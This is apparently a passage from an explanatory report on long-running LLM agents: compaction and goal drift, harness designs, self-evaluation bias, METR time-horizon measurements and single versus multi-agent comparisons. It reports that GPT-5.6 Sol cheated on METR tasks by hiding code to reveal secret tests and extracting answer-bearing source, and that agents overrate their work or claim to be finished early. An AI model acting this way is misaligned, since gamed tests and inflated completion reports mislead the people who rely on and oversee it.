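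Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error typically entered about 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after another two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

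These figures come only from failed runs, so they don't show how often agents make similar mistakes and recover. They also rely on a model, Claude, to read and classify the runs. Still, they suggest that retrying a failed piece, as OneDayAgent does, will often be the wrong remedy, because if the piece was badly planned, the new attempt starts from the same plan.

A handover can lose details even when the plan is sound. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that researches a topic on the web and later edits a document. By then it may have lost a formatting requirement or some of the evidence it found. Passing on the original request with every subtask preserves the requirement, but the evidence is kept only if the earlier agent put it in its answer or a file. TaReD passes on only the results from earlier subtasks that the planner has listed as necessary. This keeps the instructions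 short, but a worker that needs something else has to recognize that it is missing and report it.

Ma and colleagues found that the auditor may also confirm an outdated result if a new fact the user supplies during the job doesn't replace the earlier record. The user would then see a completed requirement with evidence attached, and would have to compare it with their latest instruction to find the mistake.

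A system can complete the pieces of a task correctly and still get the whole wrong. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that agents often fail a complete task despite getting most of the individual tool calls right or meeting most of the requirements for a travel plan. This is partly because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of pieces. If each of eight pieces has an independent 95% chance of being right, all eight will be right only about 66% of the time.

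The pieces may also pass their own tests and still not fit together. In the invoicing job, the conversion rules might round the tax on each line of an invoice, while the new queries round it once on the total. Either method could be acceptable, and each piece could look right to the person checking it, but some invoices would differ by a penny. The mismatch would show up only when someone compared finished invoices from the two systems.

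OneDayAgent's final check therefore covers the whole product, but it is lenient. The model is told to reject a product only if important files are missing or empty, the contents are clearly wrong, or a critical requirement has no output. A penny's difference in the tax would probably pass. In the tests, 95 of the 104 products passed at the first attempt, but only 58 tasks earned full marks on the stricter benchmark, so at least 37 products passed with faults.

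## How does an agent hold a long task together by itself?

In OneDayAgent, the harness decides when a subtask is over, what the next one receives and when to try again. An agent that gets the whole invoicing job has to make these decisions itself. It must work out what to do first, remember which queries it has already changed, carry on after its context window fills up, notice when the old and new totals don't match, and decide when to stop. It does most of this by writing a plan at the start, notes along the way, and a summary when space runs out. It may later forget anything it didn't write down.

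### When the context window fills up

An agent can fill its context window many times during a long task. In compaction, a summary replaces earlier context, and the model usually writes that summary itself before continuing. *Building an internal agent* describes a simple version that runs whenever a new message takes the prompt past 80% of the context window.

The summary may leave out something the agent needs later. According to OpenAI's 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the missing details can include why an earlier fix failed, so the agent may well try it again. The agent can also lose part of its instructions. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" for an agent's gradual loss of the original objective, and lists unusual requirements and prohibitions among the details that repeated summaries can drop. Losing a prohibition is especially dangerous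 because nothing visibly fails. If the invoicing agent forgets how a table works, a test will probably fail and it can look again, but it gets no error message if it forgets the manager's instruction to leave the live system alone and makes a change there.

A context reset avoids repeated summaries, but the new agent has only the handover and the files to work from, and each reset takes extra time and tokens. Anthropic originally needed resets because its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 would start wrapping up a job early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. Anthropic's engineers called this "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix it, because the same agent was continuing the same long session.

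With either method, the agent or its harness has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need. Newer harnesses make this choice less final by storing the old text where the agent can find it. The harness in *Building an internal agent* saves the previous context as a file. Anthropic's hosted service lets the model fetch selected parts of its event log, such as the steps just before a particular action. OpenAI's Codex lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for requirements or test results missing from its notes. The stored text helps only if the agent identifies a possible gap and searches for what is missing.

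Some models also seem to be much better than others at deciding what to remember. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports results on BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find information on the web. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% no matter how much compaction the engineers allowed. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 68% with the same setup, and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models were probably better at searching too, so better summaries may explain only part of the difference.

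### Notes, lists and helpers

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, compares a long job to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and remember nothing from the previous shift. An agent asked to build a copy of Anthropic's chat website often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. The next session then had to guess what the half-finished code was for. Later in a project, a new session would sometimes see how much was already built and declare the job done.

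Their solution began with an agent that only prepared the project. It listed more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it, and marked them all as failing. It also created a progress log, a script to start the website and a version history of the code. An agent starting a later session could check these records to see exactly how much work remained.

In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) explain that the agent had to begin every later session by reading the log, starting the website and checking that it still worked. It then picked one failing feature from the list, built it, tested it in a browser, and marked it as passing only if it worked. The engineers stored the list as structured data because their models were less likely to overwrite structured data than an ordinary text document. But a list written at the start can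 be wrong, and Wilson acknowledged that it could force later sessions to carry out bad design decisions.

The progress log's usefulness depends on what the agent chooses to record. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) recommends recording failed approaches and why they failed, since later sessions will otherwise try them again. Earlier models were poor at choosing what to record. After 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files of notes, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three of the game's badges. Opus 4.6 was also a stronger model generally, so its notes may not explain all of the difference. Anthropic has clearer evidence from another search test, where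 giving a single model, Sonnet 4.5, a folder for notes raised its score from 60.4% to 67.2%.

Notes that build up over many jobs need tidying as well. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and stored notes for patterns, such as repeated mistakes, and updates the notes. The user can approve the changes first or let the process make them automatically.

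An agent can also save space by giving part of the work to a subagent. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's advice, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens on its piece and typically returns a report of 1,000 to 2,000. The main agent sees only the report. If a subagent reads 300 invoicing queries, has doubts about two, and reports that all of them will work in the new database, the main agent won't know about the doubts unless they are in the report. The benefit can also be small. On BrowseComp, letting Opus 4.6 start subagents improved its result by 2.8% over its best runs without them.

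### How Anthropic's harness got simpler

The harness supplied the feature list and the rule of one feature per session, so the first Anthropic system still split up much of the task. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes what happened when its engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran rebuilt the system for newer models.

Rajasekaran's version for Opus 4.5 had three agents. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full product description. He told it to avoid detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in one would spread through all the later work. A generator then built the product in "sprints" of one feature each, and an evaluator tested the result.

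Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it. The evaluator could object that the proposal was wrong or the tests too weak, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a contract. After the sprint, the evaluator clicked through the program's pages as a customer would and checked what the program had stored in its database. It scored the work on several criteria. If any score fell below a fixed minimum, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

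Rajasekaran tested this harness by asking it for a program for making simple video games, and gave a single agent the same request. According to a summary in *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness planned 16 features in ten sprints, and the contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. Games made with its program worked, although the character could sink into a platform and Rajasekaran got stuck behind a wall too high to jump.

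The harness had a more ambitious plan, an independent tester and more than twenty times the budget, so the comparison can't show how much the sprints contributed. Rajasekaran then tried removing many parts of the harness at once to find out which mattered. The results got worse and he couldn't tell why, so he began removing parts one at a time. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which it described as better at planning and at staying on long tasks.

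With Opus 4.6, he removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. He kept the planner, because without it the generator started coding straight away and built a product with fewer features. The new test was to build a program for composing, recording and mixing music in a web browser. The run took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours without anyone dividing the build into pieces.

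| | First harness, Sonnet 4.5 | Second harness, Opus 4.5 | Simplified harness, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A preparatory agent lists the features | A planner writes a product description | A planner writes a product description |
| Unit of work | One feature per session | One feature per sprint | The whole product |
| When the context window fills | A fresh agent takes over | Compaction | Compaction |
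| Testing | The agent tests its own work | An evaluator tests each sprint | An evaluator tests the finished build |

These are single runs, and Rajasekaran chose the requests and judged the products himself. The games program and the music program were different jobs, so their costs don't show what the sprints would have added to the second one. The sources also differ slightly on when the models changed. Rajasekaran reports that wrapping up early largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic calls the resets "dead weight" on that model, but Prabaker and Wilson date the change to Opus 4.6. It is still clear that engineers built resets and sprints to make up for particular weaknesses and removed them when a newer model no longer seemed to need them.

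Splitting also came back, but now the model divided the work itself. By June 2026, Anthropic was recommending separate subagents for some long or highly parallel jobs, because an agent that plans and works in one context window becomes more likely to drift or stop early. Opus 4.8 split these jobs using Claude Code's dynamic workflows. Anthropic still advised against this for most ordinary coding, where the extra agents may use many more tokens for little benefit.

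### Why agents overrate their own work

The evaluator for the music program found serious gaps even though the generator had already tested its own work. Users couldn't drag clips of music along the timeline, and the instruments had no knobs or pads to play. The product description called for these features, but the generator had built only the visual display. After a round of repairs, the recording button switched on and off without recording anything. Rajasekaran eventually made a short song by typing requests to the program's built-in assistant. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music because Claude can't hear.

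When Rajasekaran asked agents to judge their own work, they tended to praise it confidently even when a person could see it was mediocre. This was worst in visual design, where no test gives a definite answer. Anthropic calls this habit "self-preferential bias", but the name doesn't explain the cause. Part of the cause may be that an agent checks its work against its own understanding of the job. If it takes a recording feature to mean a recording button, it will find the button and judge the feature complete.

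The same thing can happen with technical work that is easy to measure. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, had Opus 4.6 spend a few days writing software that predicts the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. An established program supplied the right answers, but for a while the agent compared the two programs at only one combination of settings, so it could easily miss bugs that appeared at others. It also spent hours on mistakes that an expert would have seen immediately. The agent's software eventually came within 1% of the established program across its outputs, but it was not accurate enough everywhere for serious use.

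A separate evaluator helps but doesn't remove the bias by itself, because it is also a language model and tends to rate language models' output favourably. In early runs, Rajasekaran's evaluator found real faults, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. He read its logs for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. He found this much easier than making the generator criticise its own work. The evaluator's standards therefore came largely from a person, who set them before the run began.

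For web design, Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores and told it to mark down generic layouts. The generator then revised its page 5 to 15 times. In one run, its ninth version was a polished but predictable museum website, which it then discarded to build a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. Later versions were generally better, but he regularly preferred one from the middle of a run.

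Agents may also stop before they have done everything. Anthropic gives the example of a security review in which an agent deals with 35 of 50 items and reports that it has finished. One common remedy is the "Ralph loop", a small program that sends the agent back to work whenever it claims to be done. Mishra-Sharma describes a version that asks the agent up to 20 times whether the task is really finished, stopping when it replies with an agreed word. He found that agents, when asked, often say the work falls short. Codex has a similar command, `/goal`. According to Noqta's *OpenAI's Codex CLI Adds /goal Command for Long-Horizon Autonomous Coding* (2026), Codex keeps working until it either judges that it has met the goal or reaches its token limit.

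Both methods can stop an agent from giving up too early, but they still rely on its own assessment of the result. They won't help if it mistakes a button for a recording feature. OpenAI still had this problem in its own research in late 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes assignments that looked complete but had mistakes people needed substantial work to correct.

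### What developers have disclosed about training

Some of the improvement comes from training models for long jobs, though developers have disclosed little about how they do this. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to continue across several context windows by compacting its own work. OpenAI had trained the underlying model to use tools in software engineering, mathematics and research, and the coding model's training included writing and reviewing code changes. The announcement did not explain how OpenAI trained the model to summarise its work well.

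One plausible method is to reward the model for finishing the whole job, which would reinforce whatever kind of summary helped it finish. Such a summary might still leave out things a person would want to know, such as a doubt about the tax rules that didn't affect the final test. This would be a small example of the problem with outcome supervision, since nobody would judge the summary itself.

Anthropic's engineers describe a cycle in which they notice something the model does badly, make up for it in the harness, train the next model to do it better, and then remove that part of the harness. Prabaker and Wilson add that the harness experiments contributed to research on making models work better alone. They don't describe the training method, including the length of the training jobs or what earned a reward.

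### Runs of a day or more

An agent may need a lot of written structure even when no one divides the work for it. In OpenAI's 25-hour run to build a design tool, the engineer told Codex to treat one file as the complete description of the product and plan milestones from it that were small enough to finish and test. Other files held the working rules and a running record of decisions and known problems. Codex ran its tests after each milestone and had to fix any failure before moving on. OpenAI reports that the run used about 13 million tokens and produced a working tool with shared editing, comments and version history, though the tool was "not perfect or production-ready".

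GPT-5.1-Codex-Max worked for more than 24 hours on some of OpenAI's internal tests. The company nonetheless advised developers to review its work before using it in a live system, and to use its code reviews alongside human ones.

The longest runs of 2026 often used many agents. Jarred Sumner used agents to move Bun, a widely used programming tool, from one programming language to another in eleven days, and the result passed 99.8% of Bun's existing tests. One workflow worked out how to translate the data structures, then hundreds of agents rewrote the files, with two reviewers for each file. Later agents repaired errors until the tests ran cleanly. Anthropic says the agents stay on course partly because the coordinating program keeps the plan outside the conversation, so compaction can't damage it.

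In another eleven-day run, an Anthropic research model translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable code. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that people gave only occasional high-level guidance. The agents proved about 30,300 smaller theorems and used 29,500 of them in a proof of 13 million lines. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, the first attempt with several agents stalled because they lost track of the project's state. The successful run used a shared map of which theorems depended on which others. Like the chat website's progress log, the map let agents check where the work stood instead of having to remember it.

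An agent can also run for a long time without finishing its task. The 19-day run in Epoch AI's MirrorCode cost $2,600 and was an attempt at one of its largest programs. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model had fully rebuilt a program that large, although models that fell short typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Jason Gorman (2026), who trains software developers, argues that agents are highly unlikely to work reliably over long runs. He suspects that many supposedly successful runs have failed without their owners noticing. When he is reasonably sure that nobody helped the agent, he usually finds that it didn't do the job reliably. One of his methods is mutation testing, which puts small deliberate errors into a program to see whether its tests catch them. If the tests miss those errors,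 they could easily have missed the agent's own.

His criticism is most persuasive for runs that only the agent and its owner have judged. It is much weaker against the Fermat proof, because a separate program checked every step, and against MirrorCode, because the agents never saw some of the tests. Someone running the invoicing job could get part of that protection by keeping a few months of old invoices from the agent and comparing them with the new system's output at the end. This would catch wrong totals, but only for the kinds of invoice from those months.

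## How reliable are agents over long tasks?

Checkly's overnight rewrite and the Fermat proof both ended well, but one success is weak evidence that the next run will work. Before giving an agent the invoicing job, a company needs to know how often such runs succeed, and whether an agent that can handle two-hour jobs can also handle a sixteen-hour one. Measuring this requires a large set of tasks of known length and several attempts at each.

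### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first timed skilled professionals in software, machine learning or security as they attempted most of the 170 tasks described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Picking out the shell script from a list of four files takes a person three seconds, while speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Working out from examples how to turn one data format into another, which is a little like writing the invoicing job's conversion rules, takes 56 minutes.

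METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of a task. If two experts need one hour and four hours, this gives two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. An agent then attempts every task, six times in METR's current tests, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In terms of odds, the formula is:

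Odds of success = (h ÷ t)ᵝ

Here t is the time the task takes an expert, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the value of t at which it succeeds half the time), and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an agent has odds of four to one, or an 80% chance, of completing a task a quarter as long as its horizon.

The long end of the curve is based on few tasks. METR's current set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, but only 31 would take an expert eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR moved to this set, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214.

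Trends are more trustworthy than single estimates, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the newer tasks, METR puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. People succeeded in only 286 of the 558 attempts at METR's original tasks of a minute or more, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

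How long a task takes people is also a better guide to its difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

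### Estimates of sixteen hours and more

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces METR's estimates from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Since then the estimates have become very uncertain:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
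| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out runs with cheating | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR can't find an upper limit without tasks that the agent fails, and Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest ones. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

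In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same harness. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives a horizon more than twenty times as long. METR considers none of its three estimates robust.

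METR has since extended its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November evaluations of public models. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on some capabilities remained exponential, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

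Models stronger than Mythos Preview are now available. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that the best of them can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this from Anthropic's own index of model capability, so the estimate assumes that the past relationship between the index and task length still holds for tasks this long, where METR has little data.

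### A constant chance of failure per hour

A 50% horizon of 16 hours means an agent would finish a job as hard as the invoicing move about half the time. Few companies would accept that success rate for their invoicing. We can estimate how short a job must be for a higher success rate by making the simplest assumption, that the risk of a fatal mistake is the same for each hour the work would take an expert.

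Suppose the agent gets through each hour safely with probability q. It then completes a t-hour task with probability qᵗ. If T is the 50% horizon, q multiplied by itself T times must equal one half, so q = 2^(−1/T), and:

Chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

Turning this round gives the longest task an agent can complete at a required success rate s:

t = T × log₂(1/s)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just over 5 hours, which is 16 hours multiplied by log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32. For 99% success, the multiplier is about 0.0145, which gives 14 minutes. If the invoicing job is split into eight two-hour pieces, each piece would succeed about 92% of the time, and all eight together would succeed 50% of the time, the same as the whole job. Under this model, splitting a job helps only if something between the pieces catches or repairs a failure.

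The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this reading of METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), comparing the horizon to the half-life of a radioactive substance. The pattern would make sense if a long task were a chain of smaller ones and failing any of them meant failing the whole task.

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. It puts them at about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found them to be between a sixth and a quarter of it. For GPT-5, METR originally reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR's 80% figure was 25 minutes, as cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). For Mythos Preview, the model predicts a little over 5 hours, while Naam puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours and other published figures are lower.

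### Some tasks fail every time

The most likely reason for the gap is that two tasks can take an expert the same time, yet one can be much harder for an agent. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A simple mixture reproduces the effect. Suppose the constant-failure model holds for each task, but an agent's horizon is 5.3 hours on half of them and 85 hours on the other half. Its average success rate still reaches 50% at 16 hours. But the harder tasks pull down the results on short jobs, so the agent meets any stricter standard only on shorter tasks:

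| Required success rate | Longest task if all tasks are alike | Longest task if half are much harder |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 33 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 11 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 9 minutes |

The 80% horizon in the right-hand column is 4.5 times shorter than the 50% one, within the range that Kwa and colleagues measured.

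This also limits what a company gains by running the agent again. With GPT-5's pattern, and assuming even odds on the third of tasks with varying results, an agent would fail all six attempts about 34% of the time. If every task near the horizon were a coin toss, it would do so only 1.6% of the time. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a similar pattern in an older customer-service test, where GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and on all eight attempts 25% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded on all eight only 2% of the time. An agent that has done one kind of job correctly many times is therefore more likely to succeed at that kind of job than its average suggests, and less likely to succeed at an unfamiliar one.

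The bottom row of the table is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It does publish 80% horizons, which have grown at nearly the same rate as the 50% ones, so the psychologist Gary Marcus goes too far when he objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 50% chart fails to address reliable performance at all. But nobody has measured how long a job can be before an agent fails one time in a hundred, which is the sort of figure a finance department would want.

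### Ten open models on 396 tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested more directly how success changes with task length. They ran ten models with publicly available weights on 396 tasks and recorded 23,392 attempts. The tasks covered software, web research and document processing, in equal numbers at each of four lengths. A program could score most of them.

Each task had three to six parts with different weights, so an agent could earn partial credit. In one software task, finding the cause of a slow database query earned 0.25 even if the repair failed. These are the average scores:

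| Type of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Agents became much less reliable as software tasks got longer, but length made almost no difference in document processing. This is partly because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because a model reads and compares text quickly. Software tasks that take a person just as long needed 15 to 25. Measured in tool calls, the survey of the old invoicing system might be a short job for an agent, while adapting the queries would be a long one.

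The averages combine models with very different results. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 each fully completed about 80% of the longest tasks. GLM-4.5 Air had the best score on the shortest tasks, 95%, but completed only 67% of the longest. A company that chose a model by its results on short tests could easily choose the wrong one for long tasks.

The test's limits probably account for some of the decline. Khanal and colleagues stopped every run after at most 70 steps or 120,000 input tokens, and they expected the longest tasks to need up to 60 steps. An agent that made a few mistakes could run out of steps before it recovered. The longest task category also started at two hours, far below the time horizons METR reports for newer closed models.

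Khanal and colleagues also gave the agents a notepad whose contents appeared in every later prompt. For each of the ten models, the notepad either lowered the score on long tasks or made no difference. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's search test, in which a folder for notes improved Sonnet 4.5's score. But the token limit gave Khanal's agents little chance to fill a context window, so they had less to gain from notes. Each note also used up a step. The result is a good reason not to add a notepad to jobs of this size, but it doesn't show whether an agent needs one on a job that runs overnight.

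### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

The constant-failure model doesn't account for mistakes that make later mistakes more likely. A mistake spoils the pieces that depend on it, and it may also make the agent worse at the work that follows, because the agent may treat a wrong guess in its own earlier text as fact.

Khanal and colleagues believe that agents tend to persist in their errors. Their main evidence is that success rates fell faster on longer tasks than they would if the chance of failure were the same at every step. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of the shortest tasks. If tasks in the 30-minute to 2-hour group had four times as many steps, it should have completed about 33% of them, but it completed 22%. The strongest models, however, did better than the same calculation predicts. DeepSeek V3 should have fallen from 93% to about 74%, but it completed 85%. The assumption of four times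 as many steps is also rough, so these results are weak evidence about agents in general.

Some runs ended before the agent had finished even the first part of a task. For GLM-4.5 Air, this happened on 1% of the shortest tasks and 25% of the longest. Persistent errors could cause this, but so could a harder first part or misunderstood instructions. To separate these causes, researchers would have to plant a mistake in the record of some runs and compare those runs with otherwise identical ones.

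Their measure of "meltdown", when an agent stops working coherently, has a similar weakness. It is based on a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses within five calls. The strongest models had the highest rates, up to 19%, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to more ambitious strategies. But the measure could flag a competent agent that switches tools quickly for good reasons, and could miss an agent stuck repeating one call, since that involves very little variety.

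Older transcripts suggest that language models' tendency to persist with a failing approach can change. Kwa and colleagues classified failed runs by two OpenAI models. GPT-4 repeated actions that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while the later o1 did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too soon. The two models failed on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The problem hasn't gone away, though. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, agents usually carried on despite evidence of a mistake.

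### How often people step in

METR's agents work alone on tasks with clear instructions, while researchers at OpenAI give agents whatever work they have and can correct them along the way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success rates on its researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. Even so, in the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

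Since these are only the successful tasks, agents must have completed fewer than half of all the four-to-eight-hour tasks in the sample without intervention. Under the constant-failure model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete between 71% and 84% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention. The comparison isn't quite fair to the agents, because OpenAI's figure covers months of work with older models, and an intervention doesn't prove that the agent would otherwise have failed. The researcher may have changed the request or noticed a quicker way. OpenAI also used a model to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

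Naam finds a much larger gap between tests and real work. Using later figures from OpenAI and Google, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's tests to current models put the task length for 80% success at 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

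A good part of Naam's gap may come from whose working time the estimates assume. When Kwa and colleagues compared people making real changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that METR would rate at four hours might therefore take an insider 13 to 48 minutes. If the companies' estimates assume an insider, the gap would shrink to between twofold and eightfold.

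The rest may reflect the kind of work. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, such as those without clear feedback, than on tidy ones of the same length, though performance on both improved at a similar rate. METR also found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests do. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too artificial to support any conclusions about jobs. He cites limitations that METR itself listed: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, and mistakes carry a penalty in very few tasks. The invoicing job differs on the last point, because an agent that switches the live system over too early may send customers wrong invoices before anyone can stop it.

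## Which design finishes more of the work?

A company might hope to get better than even odds on the invoicing move by dividing the job among several agents. Comparisons of the two designs are easy to get wrong, though, because a split system often also has a better harness or far more tokens, in which case a higher score doesn't show that splitting the work helped. In a few recent experiments that kept most of these things equal, the better design depended heavily on the kind of work.

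### Four kinds of work on one harness

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave four sets of long tasks to a single agent and to three published methods that split tasks among subagents. They ran the comparison on OpenAI's Codex harness with two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. No method could use more than four agents.

The command-line tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the score is the percentage completed. For the repository tasks, an agent received one document describing a Python library and had to write the whole library. The score is the average percentage of the original library's tests that the new code passed. For research reports and everyday tasks, the score depends on how many items the result satisfied in a detailed marking scheme.

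| Type of work | DeepSeek: one agent | DeepSeek: three splitting methods | Luna: one agent | Luna: three splitting methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 |
| Code repositories | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 |
| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 |
| Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 |

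The single agent scored higher in all 12 comparisons on command-line tasks and repositories, but splitting scored higher in 9 of 12 on research reports and everyday tasks. All three exceptions involved Graph-of-Agents, a method in which agents with different roles refine one another's answers.

Splitting also used more tokens in most cases. On the command-line tasks, DeepSeek working alone used 475 million input tokens and 8 million output tokens. The splitting methods used 533 to 621 million input tokens and 12 to 16 million output tokens, and completed fewer tasks. On research reports, they used 16% to 39% more input tokens and about three times as many output tokens, and scored at most three points higher.

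Yuan and colleagues also tested their own method, SAIGE, which starts with one agent and adds a subagent only where the work seems likely to divide cleanly. With DeepSeek, SAIGE scored 75.5 on command-line tasks, almost matching the single agent, and 71.8 on everyday tasks, 18 points above it. On research reports, SAIGE used slightly less input than the single agent but produced 20 million output tokens, compared with the single agent's 7 million.

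### When later steps depend on earlier ones

Yuan and colleagues explain the pattern by how much each step depends on earlier ones. They treat a trajectory as a graph in which each step is a point. A line joins step 3 to step 9 if deleting step 3 from the agent's history would make its action at step 9 clearly worse. They call a line a bridge if removing it would cut the graph in two. The steps after a bridge need only one result from before it, so a subagent can do them without the rest of the history.

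Some parts of the invoicing job are like this. Once the conversion rules are settled, several agents could each adapt a batch of queries with little need to consult the others. Designing the tables and writing the conversion rules are much harder to separate, because a decision about part-payments affects both, and a problem with one may mean changing the other.

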